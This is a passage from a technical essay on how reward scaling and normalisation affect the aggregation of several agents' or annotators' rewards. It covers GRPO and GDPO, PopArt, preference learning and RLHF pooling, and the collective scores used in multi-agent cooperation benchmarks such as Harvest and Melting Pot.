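Developers of language models have recently argued about the same choice. GRPO, the method behind the failed translations in section 7, normalises each answer's total reward within the group of answers to the same prompt. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward separately before adding them. Suppose a model gives two answers, each of which can earn two rewards of 1, and the first earns neither. GRPO gives the second an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. In Liu and colleagues' tests on tool use, mathematics and programming, GDPO did better than GRPO, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition.

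*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four attempts to use GDPO with a five-part reward, and concludes that GDPO was wrong for that setting. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that dividing rewards by their spread within a group is often reasonable when answers simply pass or fail, but criticises it when rewards measure degrees of quality. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 show a much larger difference in quality than rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, but both groups look alike after normalisation. In the paper's experiment, training went faster and reached higher rewards without the division.

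This criticism also applies to normalising after the sum. Dividing every total by the same σ leaves priorities unchanged, but using a different σ for each prompt gives more weight to prompts on which the answers' total rewards hardly differ. Similarly, in a multi-agent environment, normalising the total separately in each scenario gives more weight to scenarios in which the total hardly varies.

Olaleye and colleagues tried a further correction for rewards that rise and fall together, which are partly counted twice. This correction can make a weight negative. With intended weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens once the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics task, the reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training because the corrected objective penalised correct formatting. A programmer who applied the same correction to several agents' rewards could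 inadvertently train them to lower one agent's return.

### Multi-task PopArt as deliberate reweighting

Sometimes programmers want to change the weight each task gets. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one agent to play 57 Atari games. Games with large or frequent rewards caused larger updates, so the agent neglected the others. Hessel and colleagues gave each game its own mean, spread and value prediction, and divided each game's policy updates by that game's spread. Their stated aim was for every game to have a similar influence on learning.

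The evaluation compared the same agent with and without PopArt by its median score across games, with each game scored relative to a random player and a human.

| Rewards during training | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped to between −1 and 1 | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original | 0.3% | 107.0% |

An agent with separate value predictions but no normalisation did slightly worse than the one without PopArt, so the extra predictions do not explain the improvement. PopArt also raised the average score from 58.4% to 72.8% on 30 tasks in a 3D environment, including new test levels. These scores are old, but programmers still use the idea. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that gives the advantages in every task the same variance, but notes that this does not account for differences in how far learning has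 progressed on each task.

The median score treats all games alike, so it suits a method that gives them similar influence. An owner who cared mainly about one game would have wanted other weights. Conflicts between tasks also differ from conflicts between agents. A large enough network could, in principle, play every game as well as possible, and its policy would then be the best one at any positive weights. The weights matter in practice because the games share the network's limited capacity. But more capacity cannot remove the conflict between two robots that need the same aisle.

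### Weights that drift

The spread of an agent's returns depends on what all the agents do, so it changes as they learn. In Hessel and colleagues' experiment, the average return in one game rose above 2,500, while in another it never exceeded 15. In some games, the statistics changed by several orders of magnitude during training. If a programmer divides each agent's returns by their current spread before summing, the agents' weights in the sum also change during training, so the objective is no longer fixed.

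Suppose a planner controls both players in the prisoner's dilemma and maximises the sum of their normalised payoffs. At k = 2, if Row always defects and Column sometimes cooperates, Row gets 10 and Column gets 0 when Column cooperates, and Row gets 2 and Column gets 1 when Column defects. Row's payoffs vary over a range eight times as wide as Column's, so after normalisation one of Column's points counts as much as eight of Row's.

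| Outcome | Row's payoff ÷ 8, plus Column's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3.75 |
| Only Row defects | 1.25 |
| Only Column defects | 5 |
| Both defect | 1.25 |

The planner's objective now favours Column defecting alone. But if the players switch roles, so that Column always defects and Row sometimes cooperates, Column's spread becomes larger and the objective favours Row defecting alone. Training could alternate between the two, or settle somewhere that depends on how quickly the statistics respond. Dividing by the spread cancels the reward scale k, so these results are the same for every k, but it also makes the objective depend on the agents' current behaviour.

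Freezing the normalisation statistics keeps the objective from drifting during training. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) measures each reward's mean and spread from the model's behaviour before training and never updates them. The objective's weights still depend on that initial behaviour.

A programmer who has already chosen an exchange rate between the agents' gains can avoid both problems by applying it first and normalising only the total. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) does something similar for one robot with several rewards. It subtracts each component's mean but divides all components by the spread of their sum, which preserves their relative sizes. Each agent's value network can still have its own normalised targets, as long as the programmer converts the predictions back to the original units before combining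 advantages.

### What to log and report

Someone who trains agents on a combined reward can make the effects of normalisation visible with a few records:

1. State whether scaling happens before or after the agents' rewards are combined, including any step that a library carries out by default. Give the formula and the weights.
2. Save every agent's raw return, before clipping or normalisation, and calculate the collective return from these figures.
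3. If the scaling comes before the sum, plot each σᵢ over the course of training, together with the exchange rate that the spreads imply (σ₁/σ₂ for two agents). If this rate crosses the value at which the preferred joint policy changes, say so.
4. Say which data the statistics come from (a group, a batch, a running average or a frozen sample), how fast they adapt, and what lower limit σ has. Record how often an agent's spread reaches that limit, because from then on the limit sets its weight.
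5. List the settings that have a fixed size in reward units, such as the entropy bonus and clipping limits. Then repeat the training with one agent's rewards multiplied by 0.1 and by 10, and convert its returns back to the original units. If the agents learn only from their own rewards, a large change in behaviour indicates that the algorithm is sensitive to scale. If they learn from a plain sum, the weights have changed as well, so divide the agent's rewards by the same factor just before adding them up to separate the two effects.

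## Adding up rewards inferred from behaviour or preference data

Nobody has written a reward function for a person, as designers do for robots and game-playing agents, so researchers who want an AI system to serve people infer each person's reward from what that person does or chooses. Even unlimited data may leave the scale of such a reward undetermined. When a method produces definite numbers, their unit usually comes from an assumption about how often people choose the option they like less.

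### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. Under any reward function in this set, the agent's action in each state must have an expected return at least as high as any other action's. These inequalities still hold if we multiply all the rewards by 1,000. They also hold if every reward is 0, because then no action is better than any other.

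Optimal behaviour leaves more than the scale of an agent's rewards undetermined. Suppose the warehouse's forklift can choose among the three joint policies, and it gives itself priority. Its returns are 8 for forklift-first, 3 for sweeper-first and 2 for mutual blocking, but it would make the same choice if they were 8, 7 and 2. Forklift-first has the higher sum under the actual returns, by 10 to 9, but sweeper-first would have the higher sum under the alternative returns, by 13 to 10. Normalising the forklift's range would not help, because the range is 6 in both cases.

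Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, assuming an unlimited amount of each. The last column of the table applies their results to a planner who adds up the rewards of several agents in the environment where the data came from. A trajectory is one complete run through the environment.

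| Data about each agent | What stays undetermined | Can this change the ranking by sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal, including the scale | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectories | The scale, and sometimes the relative size of differences | Yes |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | The scale, and potential shaping | Yes, through the scale |
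| Noisy behaviour, with a known noise level | Potential shaping, and changes that keep each action's expected reward the same | No |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories, with a known noise level | Only the rewards for impossible events | No |

Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel, except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies by summed return stays the same.

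Skalse and colleagues call a data source sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. Optimal behaviour is sufficient for computing one agent's optimal policy, because the scale of the reward does not affect that policy, but not for maximising the sum of two agents' rewards, because the result depends on the ratio of their scales.

Someone who always picks the better option shows us only which option is better. If they sometimes choose wrongly, and we know exactly how the rate of mistakes falls as the difference in value between the options grows, we can infer the size of that difference from how often they make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the precise pattern of mistakes we assume, and that people rarely follow such a pattern exactly.

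A planner who infers people's rewards by watching them separately, then acts for all of them together, is also using those rewards in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, behaviour in the old environment may reveal almost nothing about the reward for an action whose consequences have changed.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (*Policy Aggregation*, 2024) avoid adding rewards because doubling an agent's reward function would not change the actions we observe. For each agent, they score a policy by the share of all possible policies that the agent likes less. One of their methods, based on the Borda count voting rule, adds up these shares. Another, quantile fairness, is meant to find a policy that every agent ranks highly, and it did especially well on fairness in their experiments.

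Like the shares that Echenique and Núñez use, these depend on how we measure the set of policies but not on reward scales. Alamdari and colleagues represent a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action, and they measure volumes in that space, so adding a second button that does the same thing as the first would change the volumes. The method also needs each agent's ranking of all the policies. They assume that someone has already recovered each reward accurately except for its unit and zero, but optimal behaviour alone doesn't provide that much information.

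### Preferences in units of choice noise

Language-model developers mostly infer rewards from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The usual assumption about these choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person with reward function r picks x over y with probability

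σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If a person picks x with probability p, we can invert the formula to calculate the difference in reward, which is ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose Ann picks response X over response Y 73% of the time, and Bob picks Y over X 95% of the time. Ann's inferred reward difference is ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.0 in favour of X, and Bob's is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 in favour of Y. The sum favours Y by about 1.9, but Bob may just be more consistent than Ann.

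In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) state explicitly the assumption that hides this problem. An annotator whose judgements have random noise of size τ picks x over y with probability σ((u(x) − u(y))/τ). They set τ = 1 for every annotator "for simplicity", as most work on the subject effectively does. But choices determine only the ratio of the utility difference to τ. If Bob's noise is less than about 0.34 times Ann's, his utility difference is smaller than hers, and X has the larger sum.

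Collecting more comparisons would make the estimates of 73% and 95% more precise, but it would not separate τ from the utilities. If Bob picked Y every time, his best-fitting utility difference would be infinite, and he would outweigh any number of people like Ann.

Some models give each annotator a separate consistency parameter, β = 1/τ. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a larger β means an annotator's choices follow the reward more closely. Separate parameters work when all annotators judge the same thing, such as which proof is correct, because then someone who agrees less often with the common ranking must be noisier. If Ann and Bob want different things, there is no common ranking to compare them with, and doubling Bob's β while halving his utilities leaves his predicted choices unchanged.

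A developer could test how careful Bob and Ann are by asking them questions that have a right answer. If Bob made fewer mistakes than Ann, this would be some evidence that his 95% overstates the strength of his preference. The developer would still have to assume that people who are more careful on those questions are also more careful on questions of taste.

Asking for ratings instead of comparisons still leaves a problem of scale, because people use rating scales differently. *PEBS* (2026) points out that on a scale from 0 to 100, some annotators bunch their ratings together and others spread them out. Pooling the ratings confuses these habits with differences in quality. Normalising each annotator's ratings removes the effect of these habits, but it also removes any real difference in how much the annotators care.

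### What a pooled reward model maximises

Most developers fit one reward model to all annotators' comparisons, as if a single person had made every choice, instead of estimating a reward for each annotator. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what this procedure does when annotators disagree. Under ideal conditions, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a response drawn at random from the candidates.

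The conditions are that the developer knows the true share of annotators who prefer each response to each other one, and that the reward model can give every response any score. The proof looks at one response y at a time. If the model predicts that y wins less often on average than it really does, raising r(y) improves the fit. If the model predicts too many wins, lowering r(y) improves the fit. At the best fit, then,

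Borda(y) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the candidates z.

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher reward has a higher Borda score. According to Halpern and colleagues, mathematicians have rediscovered versions of this identity several times since Ernst Zermelo's work, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF.

Ranking by Borda score can differ from ranking by average utility, even if everyone's choices are equally noisy. In the example from section 3, 70% of users value a response at 1, the other 30% value it at −6, and everyone values the alternative at 0, so the response's average utility is −1.1. But the first group picks the response 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so it wins 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.002 ≈ 51% of comparisons. The pooled model gives it a reward of about 0.05 and ranks it first. Aouad and colleagues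 point out that it would rank first however much the 30% disliked it, because their probability of picking it can't fall below zero.

Aouad and colleagues derive a general version of this effect for a model in which utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and the differences in features follow a normal distribution. The pooled model then averages people's feature weights, counting each person in proportion to the average variance of their choices across pairs of responses. For each pair, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person chooses one response over the other. Someone whose choices are nearly certain for every pair has almost no influence. Pooling can thus give consistent people less influence, whereas adding up separate Bradley–Terry rewards gives them more.

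The ranking also depends on which responses are compared. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 40% prefer B to A, and all of them choose without noise. A has the higher Borda score. The developer then adds B′, a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and B′ always, for an average of 70%, so B now ranks first. This is a practical concern because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others, which requires a measure of how similar two responses are.

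Borda scores therefore have a common unit, a share of the candidate responses. A strong preference counts for more than a weak one only if other candidates lie between the two responses, or if the annotator's choices are noisy enough to reveal its strength. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers also replace the annotators' individual choices with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This discards the size of each majority, and responses then rank by how many majority contests they win.

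Sometimes no reward can fit the pooled choices. In an example from Dong and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. To fit these choices, the Bradley–Terry model would need a reward difference of ln 2 in each comparison. But r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to 0, not 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.1, so the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model that distinguishes more responses loses less information but also encounters more such cycles. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

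Restricting the reward model to a weighted sum of fixed features can have a worse effect. The fitted model sometimes gives the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers, a result Halpern and colleagues attribute to Luise Ge and colleagues. Changing units can't explain this, because no sum of the annotators' utilities with positive weights could rank the responses that way.

### How much average utility can be lost

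If each person makes only one comparison, pooled data can't always show which response has the higher average utility. If the shares in the earlier example were instead about 68% of users who value the response at 1 and 32% who value it at −6, the response would win exactly half of its comparisons. It would also win half if everyone were indifferent, but its average utility would then be 0 rather than −1.2.

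Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how costly this can be. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), with the same β for everyone. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

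(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The lowest distortion any method can guarantee is about 1.08 at β = 1, where a person with utilities of 1 and 0 for two responses picks the better one 73% of the time. It rises to about 2.5 at β = 5, where the same person picks the better one 99% of the time, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the highest average utility. Distortion grows with β because more reliable choices contain less information about how strongly people feel.

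Standard RLHF does worse than this limit, with at least about twice the minimum distortion when β is large. Developers also usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues prove that with this penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently, this distortion can be unlimited even when β is fixed.

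Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum. The "Nash" in its name refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare. In the underlying game, two players each choose a probability distribution over responses, and a player wins when a random annotator prefers its response. The equilibrium distribution is one that no other distribution beats more than half the time. The method never adds up anyone's rewards, but the guarantee about average utility still assumes a common scale.

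That scale comes from the shared β rather than the limits of 0 and 1, since Gölz and colleagues allow one person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 0.1. With β = 5, the first person picks the best response over the worst 99% of the time and the second only 62% of the time. In the model, the second person is less consistent because they have less at stake. If we normalised both ranges to 1, we would have to attribute that inconsistency to noisier judgement, and the same choices would lead to a different average.

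Asking each annotator for more comparisons can remove some of the uncertainty. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the distribution of preferences in a population, under some conditions on its structure. A developer can then maximise the sum of utilities, their product or any other welfare function. One comparison per annotator is not enough, because an indifferent population and one split between strong opposing preferences can produce the same win rates. Response times may also help to show how strongly people feel. But more comparisons would still measure each person's preferences in units of the noise in that person's choices.

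In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let a language model respond differently to different users. Their method uses one comparison per user and covers many overlapping groups at once. With enough data, it gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one choice per person for training and measuring the results with other people's ratings. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees was on average 1.08 times as good as what the new method gave them, compared with 1.28 times under Nash learning.

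The guarantee assumes "a common inverse temperature", meaning that everyone has the same β. The coffee results instead assume that a rating point is worth the same to every drinker, which *PEBS* gives reasons to doubt. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the model is free to choose it, the loss for that group approaches zero. The common scale then hardly matters, because a response that everyone likes best has the largest sum whatever units each person's rewards are in.

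### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues' Sign Estimator is meant to recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons. Standard training fits the reward model to the size of each majority. The Sign Estimator instead fits it to agree with as many individual choices as possible about which response is better, regardless of how much better. This requires changing only the formula that measures the reward model's errors.

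If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. Let d be the average utility of response x minus that of response y. If d = 0, then for everyone who prefers x by some amount, someone else prefers y by the same amount, so half of people prefer x. If d is above 0, everyone's difference shifts towards x, and more than half prefer it.

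Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated personas based on real users, without requiring symmetry. Its estimate of the direction of the average preference was off by 41°, compared with 63° for standard RLHF. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked differently from the population average fell from 12% to 8%.

The model gives everyone the same noise, but the argument also works if some people are noisier than others, as long as noisiness is unrelated to their preferences, because the two sides still balance at d = 0 for each level of noise. This protects the estimate against some differences in consistency that would distort a sum of Bradley–Terry rewards. The protection fails if the people who like x also read more carefully.

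Symmetry is a strong condition, and whether it holds depends on the units used for people's utilities. It fails in the example with 70% at 1 and 30% at −6. With only two responses, the Sign Estimator chooses the one the majority prefers, so like standard RLHF it picks the response with an average of −1.1.

### A separate reward for each person or group

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes reward models that adapt to individual users. A system that answers each user separately can follow that user's reward without comparing it with anyone else's, but choosing one response for everyone requires combining their rewards.

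Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, record which party, a person or a group, made each comparison. They estimate a reward function for each party and then choose a policy that maximises the sum, the product or the minimum of the parties' expected rewards. Because the estimates are uncertain, they judge each policy by the least favourable rewards plausible given the data. They prove that the chosen policy gets closer to the best one as the number of comparisons grows.

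One of their examples shows that pooling can hide which response is a compromise. Half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Each response wins half of its comparisons, so a pooled reward model can't distinguish them. Summing the two groups' values doesn't distinguish them either, because the total is 1 for every response. The minimum and the product of the two values are both highest for B, the compromise.

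But comparisons don't determine the additive constant in a party's reward function. Adding 2 to all of party 2's rewards, for example, would leave every predicted choice the same. The table shows what happens if we make this change.

| Response | Rewards (party 1, party 2) | Minimum | Product | Rewards after adding 2 for party 2 | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
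| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5, 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 3 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum and the product now select A, while the sums are still tied. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't provide the comparable levels required for the minimum or the disagreement point required for the product.

Zhong and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that each party's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features plus a constant C₀, which is the same for every party and large enough to keep all rewards positive. They acknowledge that C₀ cancels out of every comparison and that different values may lead to different policies. For example, suppose one policy gives two parties 4 and 0 before the constant is added, and another gives them 1.5 each. The second policy has the larger product of rewards when C₀ = 1 (6.25 to 5), but the first does when C₀ = 10 (140 to 132.25). Similarly, if a developer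 shifted the zero of one feature, each party's reward would change by a constant that depends on how much the party cares about that feature, and maximising the minimum reward could then favour a different policy. Summing the rewards avoids both problems, but the unit is again set by the noise in the parties' choices, which Zhong and colleagues assume is the same for every party.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort annotators into groups with similar preferences while learning a reward model for each group, so they don't need to know in advance who belongs to which group. They then train the language model to maximise the expected reward of the group that has the lowest. They prove that a single reward model can't represent sufficiently diverse preferences, and report that their method works better in experiments with the language models GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B. *MPO*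 (2025) objects that training several reward models takes a lot of compute and that balancing them makes training unstable.

Which group counts as worst off depends on where each reward model's zero is set, so a developer who wants to use the minimum has to choose the zeros deliberately. One way is to measure each group's gains relative to the response the original language model would have given. Using the minimum then protects the group that has gained least from training, even if that group was the most satisfied to begin with.

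## Reading collective scores in cooperation benchmarks

Cooperation benchmarks often report the sum or average of the agents' rewards. This becomes a problem when agents want different things or act for different people, though it seems harmless when every agent earns the same reward for the same achievement. Some benchmarks avoid adding payoffs, but each loses some information by doing so.

### Cleanup, Harvest and their usual metrics

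Many tests of cooperation use sequential social dilemmas, which extend the prisoner's dilemma to environments where agents act over hundreds of steps. The best-known examples are Harvest, an apple-picking game, and Cleanup, a river-cleaning game. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check that such an environment is a dilemma. Because no single action means "defect", the researcher first sorts whole policies into cooperative and defecting ones, then compares their returns. Each agent must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, when others exploit it, or when it alternates between exploiting and being exploited. It must also have a reason to defect, against either a cooperator or a defector. As in the prisoner's dilemma, rescaling an agent's rewards doesn't affect these conditions.

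The same is not true of all the metrics that researchers use to judge the agents. Demir and colleagues list four common ones:

- **Efficiency** is the total reward per step.
- **Equality** is how evenly the agents share the rewards. A common formula is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which gives 1 when all returns are the same.
- **Sustainability** is the average time step at which agents receive positive rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it is about 500 if agents collect apples steadily and about 100 if they strip the trees in the first 200 steps.
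- **Peace** is the number of agents minus the average number out of play. In Harvest, agents can zap each other with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps.

Multiplying one agent's rewards by 10 changes efficiency and usually equality. If behaviour stays the same, the other two metrics don't change, because they are based on time steps and removals.

In the usual versions of Harvest and Cleanup, an apple earns 1 point for the agent that eats it, so the collective return is the number of apples eaten. Equal weights are easy to justify here because the agents are interchangeable, unlike the forklift and the sweeper.

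### When an apple is worth more to some agents

Demir and colleagues also built a version of Harvest in which five agents earn 0.5 points per apple and the other five earn 1.5. The table compares three possible outcomes in such an environment.

| Outcome | Apples per low-reward agent | Apples per high-reward agent | Total apples | Collective return | Equality of returns | Equality of apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
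| Equal numbers of apples | 50 | 50 | 500 | 500 | 0.75 | 1 |
| High-reward agents take most | 10 | 80 | 450 | 625 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Equal returns | 75 | 25 | 500 | 375 | 1 | 0.75 |

The second outcome has the largest collective return, although it has the fewest apples and the least equality by either measure. By the range-of-weights test, it beats the first outcome only if an apple is worth at least 4/3 as much to a high-reward agent as to a low-reward one. The reward functions set this ratio at 3. The high total is a reason to favour the second outcome if the reward functions describe a real difference in need, but not if a designer chose 0.5 and 1.5 just to make the agents different.

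Adding a constant to one player's payoffs also changes how equal an outcome looks, though it doesn't change how outcomes rank by sum. In one of Demir and colleagues' examples, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but one has a previous conviction that adds 5 years to their sentence in every outcome. If this prisoner betrays a silent partner, the betrayer serves 5 years and the partner serves 3. Someone who compared the sentences directly might conclude that the betrayer was the victim.

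Training methods that reward equality, such as inequity aversion, can have the same flaw. If all ten agents in the asymmetric Harvest show equal restraint, the low-reward agents still fall behind, and the method penalises everyone for the gap. In Demir and colleagues' experiments, the low-reward agents trained this way stopped moving altogether, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Sustainability was high among the high-reward agents, so that figure alone would have looked like a success. With social value orientation, a related method, both types zapped equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting high-reward agents because this narrowed the gap in rewards.

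Their remedy is to rescale each agent's recent rewards between that agent's lowest and highest levels so far in the episode. They use these normalised figures only to compare agents, and leave the environment's rewards unchanged. They also let the designer give stronger social motives to agents with more influence, and have agents learn about each other's rewards only from those nearby. With these changes, the difference in time out of play disappeared in Harvest. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking the other player's coins hurts that player, both types learned to collect only their own. The main experiments made all three changes at once, so they don't show how much the normalisation contributed.

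This scale can also mislead. Suppose two agents' recent rewards both started from 0. The first agent's rewards have never risen above 2 and now stand at 2, so it scores 1. The second agent's rewards once reached 10 and now stand at 5, so it scores 0.5, and the poorer agent counts as better off. For evaluation, Demir and colleagues report the returns of each type of agent separately, which is simpler and safer.

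### Whose returns Melting Pot counts

Melting Pot, the suite from which Willis and colleagues took their reward-exchange environments, tests whether agents can deal with unfamiliar agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, combine an environment with a background population of already trained agents. The agents under test, called the focal population, can train in the environment but do not encounter the background agents until the test. The focal agents are the majority in some tests and a small minority in others.

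The main score is the focal per-capita return. If m of the players are focal, it is

(1/m) · (the sum of the focal players' returns).

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) don't use the total for all players in *Melting Pot 2.0*, which has more than 50 environments and 250 test scenarios, because some of the environments are zero-sum. The total in those environments is 0 however well or badly anyone plays. The focal average avoids this problem, but in zero-sum environments it measures how well the agents compete.

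In other environments, the focal average can rise while the group does worse. Suppose two focal visitors join six background players, and all eight would get 10 each if the visitors cooperated. If the visitors instead exploit the background players, the visitors get 14 each and the background players get 8. The focal average rises by 40%, while the group's total falls from 80 to 76. Leibo and colleagues suggest also reporting the average and inequality of the background players' returns, partly because harm to these players may indicate how the agents would affect people.

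The players can also have different tastes. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries, which ripen faster when one colour dominates. Eight players prefer red and eight prefer green, and each earns 2 points for eating a berry of their preferred colour and 1 point for the other. If everyone eats one berry, an all-red field and an all-green field both yield 24 points. Doubling the green-lovers' rewards would change the totals to 32 for red and 40 for green, so the tie depends on the designers' decision to give both groups the same reward values.

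In one test scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve background players who plant green. To cooperate, the focal players have to accept a green field, a convention that suits others better. In another scenario, the background players plant red, which the focal players also prefer, so a higher return there would not by itself show better cooperation.

### Scaling across environments and across agents

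To average results from scenarios with such different returns, Agapiou and colleagues rescale each one:

score = (focal return − worst return)/(best return − worst return).

The worst and best returns come from the tested agents, which include two kinds of baseline. One acts at random, and the other, called the exploiter, trains directly on the test scenario to maximise its own return.

This is range normalisation again, but it puts scenarios rather than agents on a common scale. Within a scenario, it subtracts the same number from every focal player's return and divides by the same number, so it can't change which joint policy has the highest focal average. But it can change which training method ranks first overall. Suppose method X gets 10 and 4 in two scenarios, method Y gets 8.5 and 5, and the ranges are 0 to 10 and 0 to 5. Y ranks first, with an average normalised score of 0.925 to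 X's 0.9. If the worst agent in the second scenario had scored −20 instead of 0, X would rank first, with 0.98 to Y's 0.925.

Coins had a similar problem. Random play does so badly there that every trained agent got a high normalised score, but when Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate. In several other scenarios, the exploiter did no better than random play, which also inflated the other agents' scores.

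To correct for differences between players, an evaluator would have to rescale each player's return before averaging, which Melting Pot's normalisation doesn't do. If red-lovers earned ten times as much per berry as green-lovers, a normalised focal average would still mostly reflect the red-lovers' returns.

Reward scale also affects the results through training. Version 2.0 added PopArt, the normalisation method from section 9, to two of the three learning algorithms. The simplest algorithm then moved from last place to first. Agapiou and colleagues think PopArt is the main reason, so the change in ranking may have little to do with social skills.

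Agents trained to maximise the average return of all players scored lower overall than versions that maximised their own returns, though in Cleanup only the agents trained on the average return did significantly better than random play. Learning from a shared reward is difficult because an agent can't easily tell whether its own actions or someone else's produced the reward.

### What the high scores hide

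In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-analysed a contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for 51 unseen Melting Pot scenarios. The organisers had tagged each scenario with the social skills it required, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate tags and tags that were not associated with lower scores, which left seven. They then estimated, for each entry, a probability θⱼ of having each skill and a base rate ρ of succeeding when a skill isn't needed.

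The model predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven factors, one for each skill. The factor is θⱼ if the scenario requires skill j and ρ if it doesn't. With ρ = 0.95, the predicted score is about 0.70 when the scenario requires no skills. If it requires only reciprocity and the entry's θ for that skill is 0.5, the prediction falls to about 0.37.

Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base rates but did not consistently have more of the social skills, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winning team wrote rules by hand for particular environments. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't help.

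These estimates measure skill only indirectly. The model treats low scores in scenarios tagged "reciprocity" as evidence that an entry lacks that skill, but those scenarios might be hard for other reasons. Some tags apply to few scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues did not model differences between environments. They also compared skills only among entries whose scores the model predicted reasonably well. Still, an average over all 51 scenarios doesn't show whether an entry cooperates well or just collects apples efficiently.

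### Counting cooperators instead of payoffs

Language-model agents can be scored differently in Concordia, a platform for simulating social situations in text. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a 2024 contest with five settings, including haggling over a price and organising collective action by workers. They designed scenarios in which an agent does well only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain, and classified the possible strategies as cooperative or non-cooperative in advance. Their protocol scores an agent by the proportion of the population that plays jointly cooperative strategies, which lets them "sidestep many well-known problems involving interpersonal comparisons of welfare".

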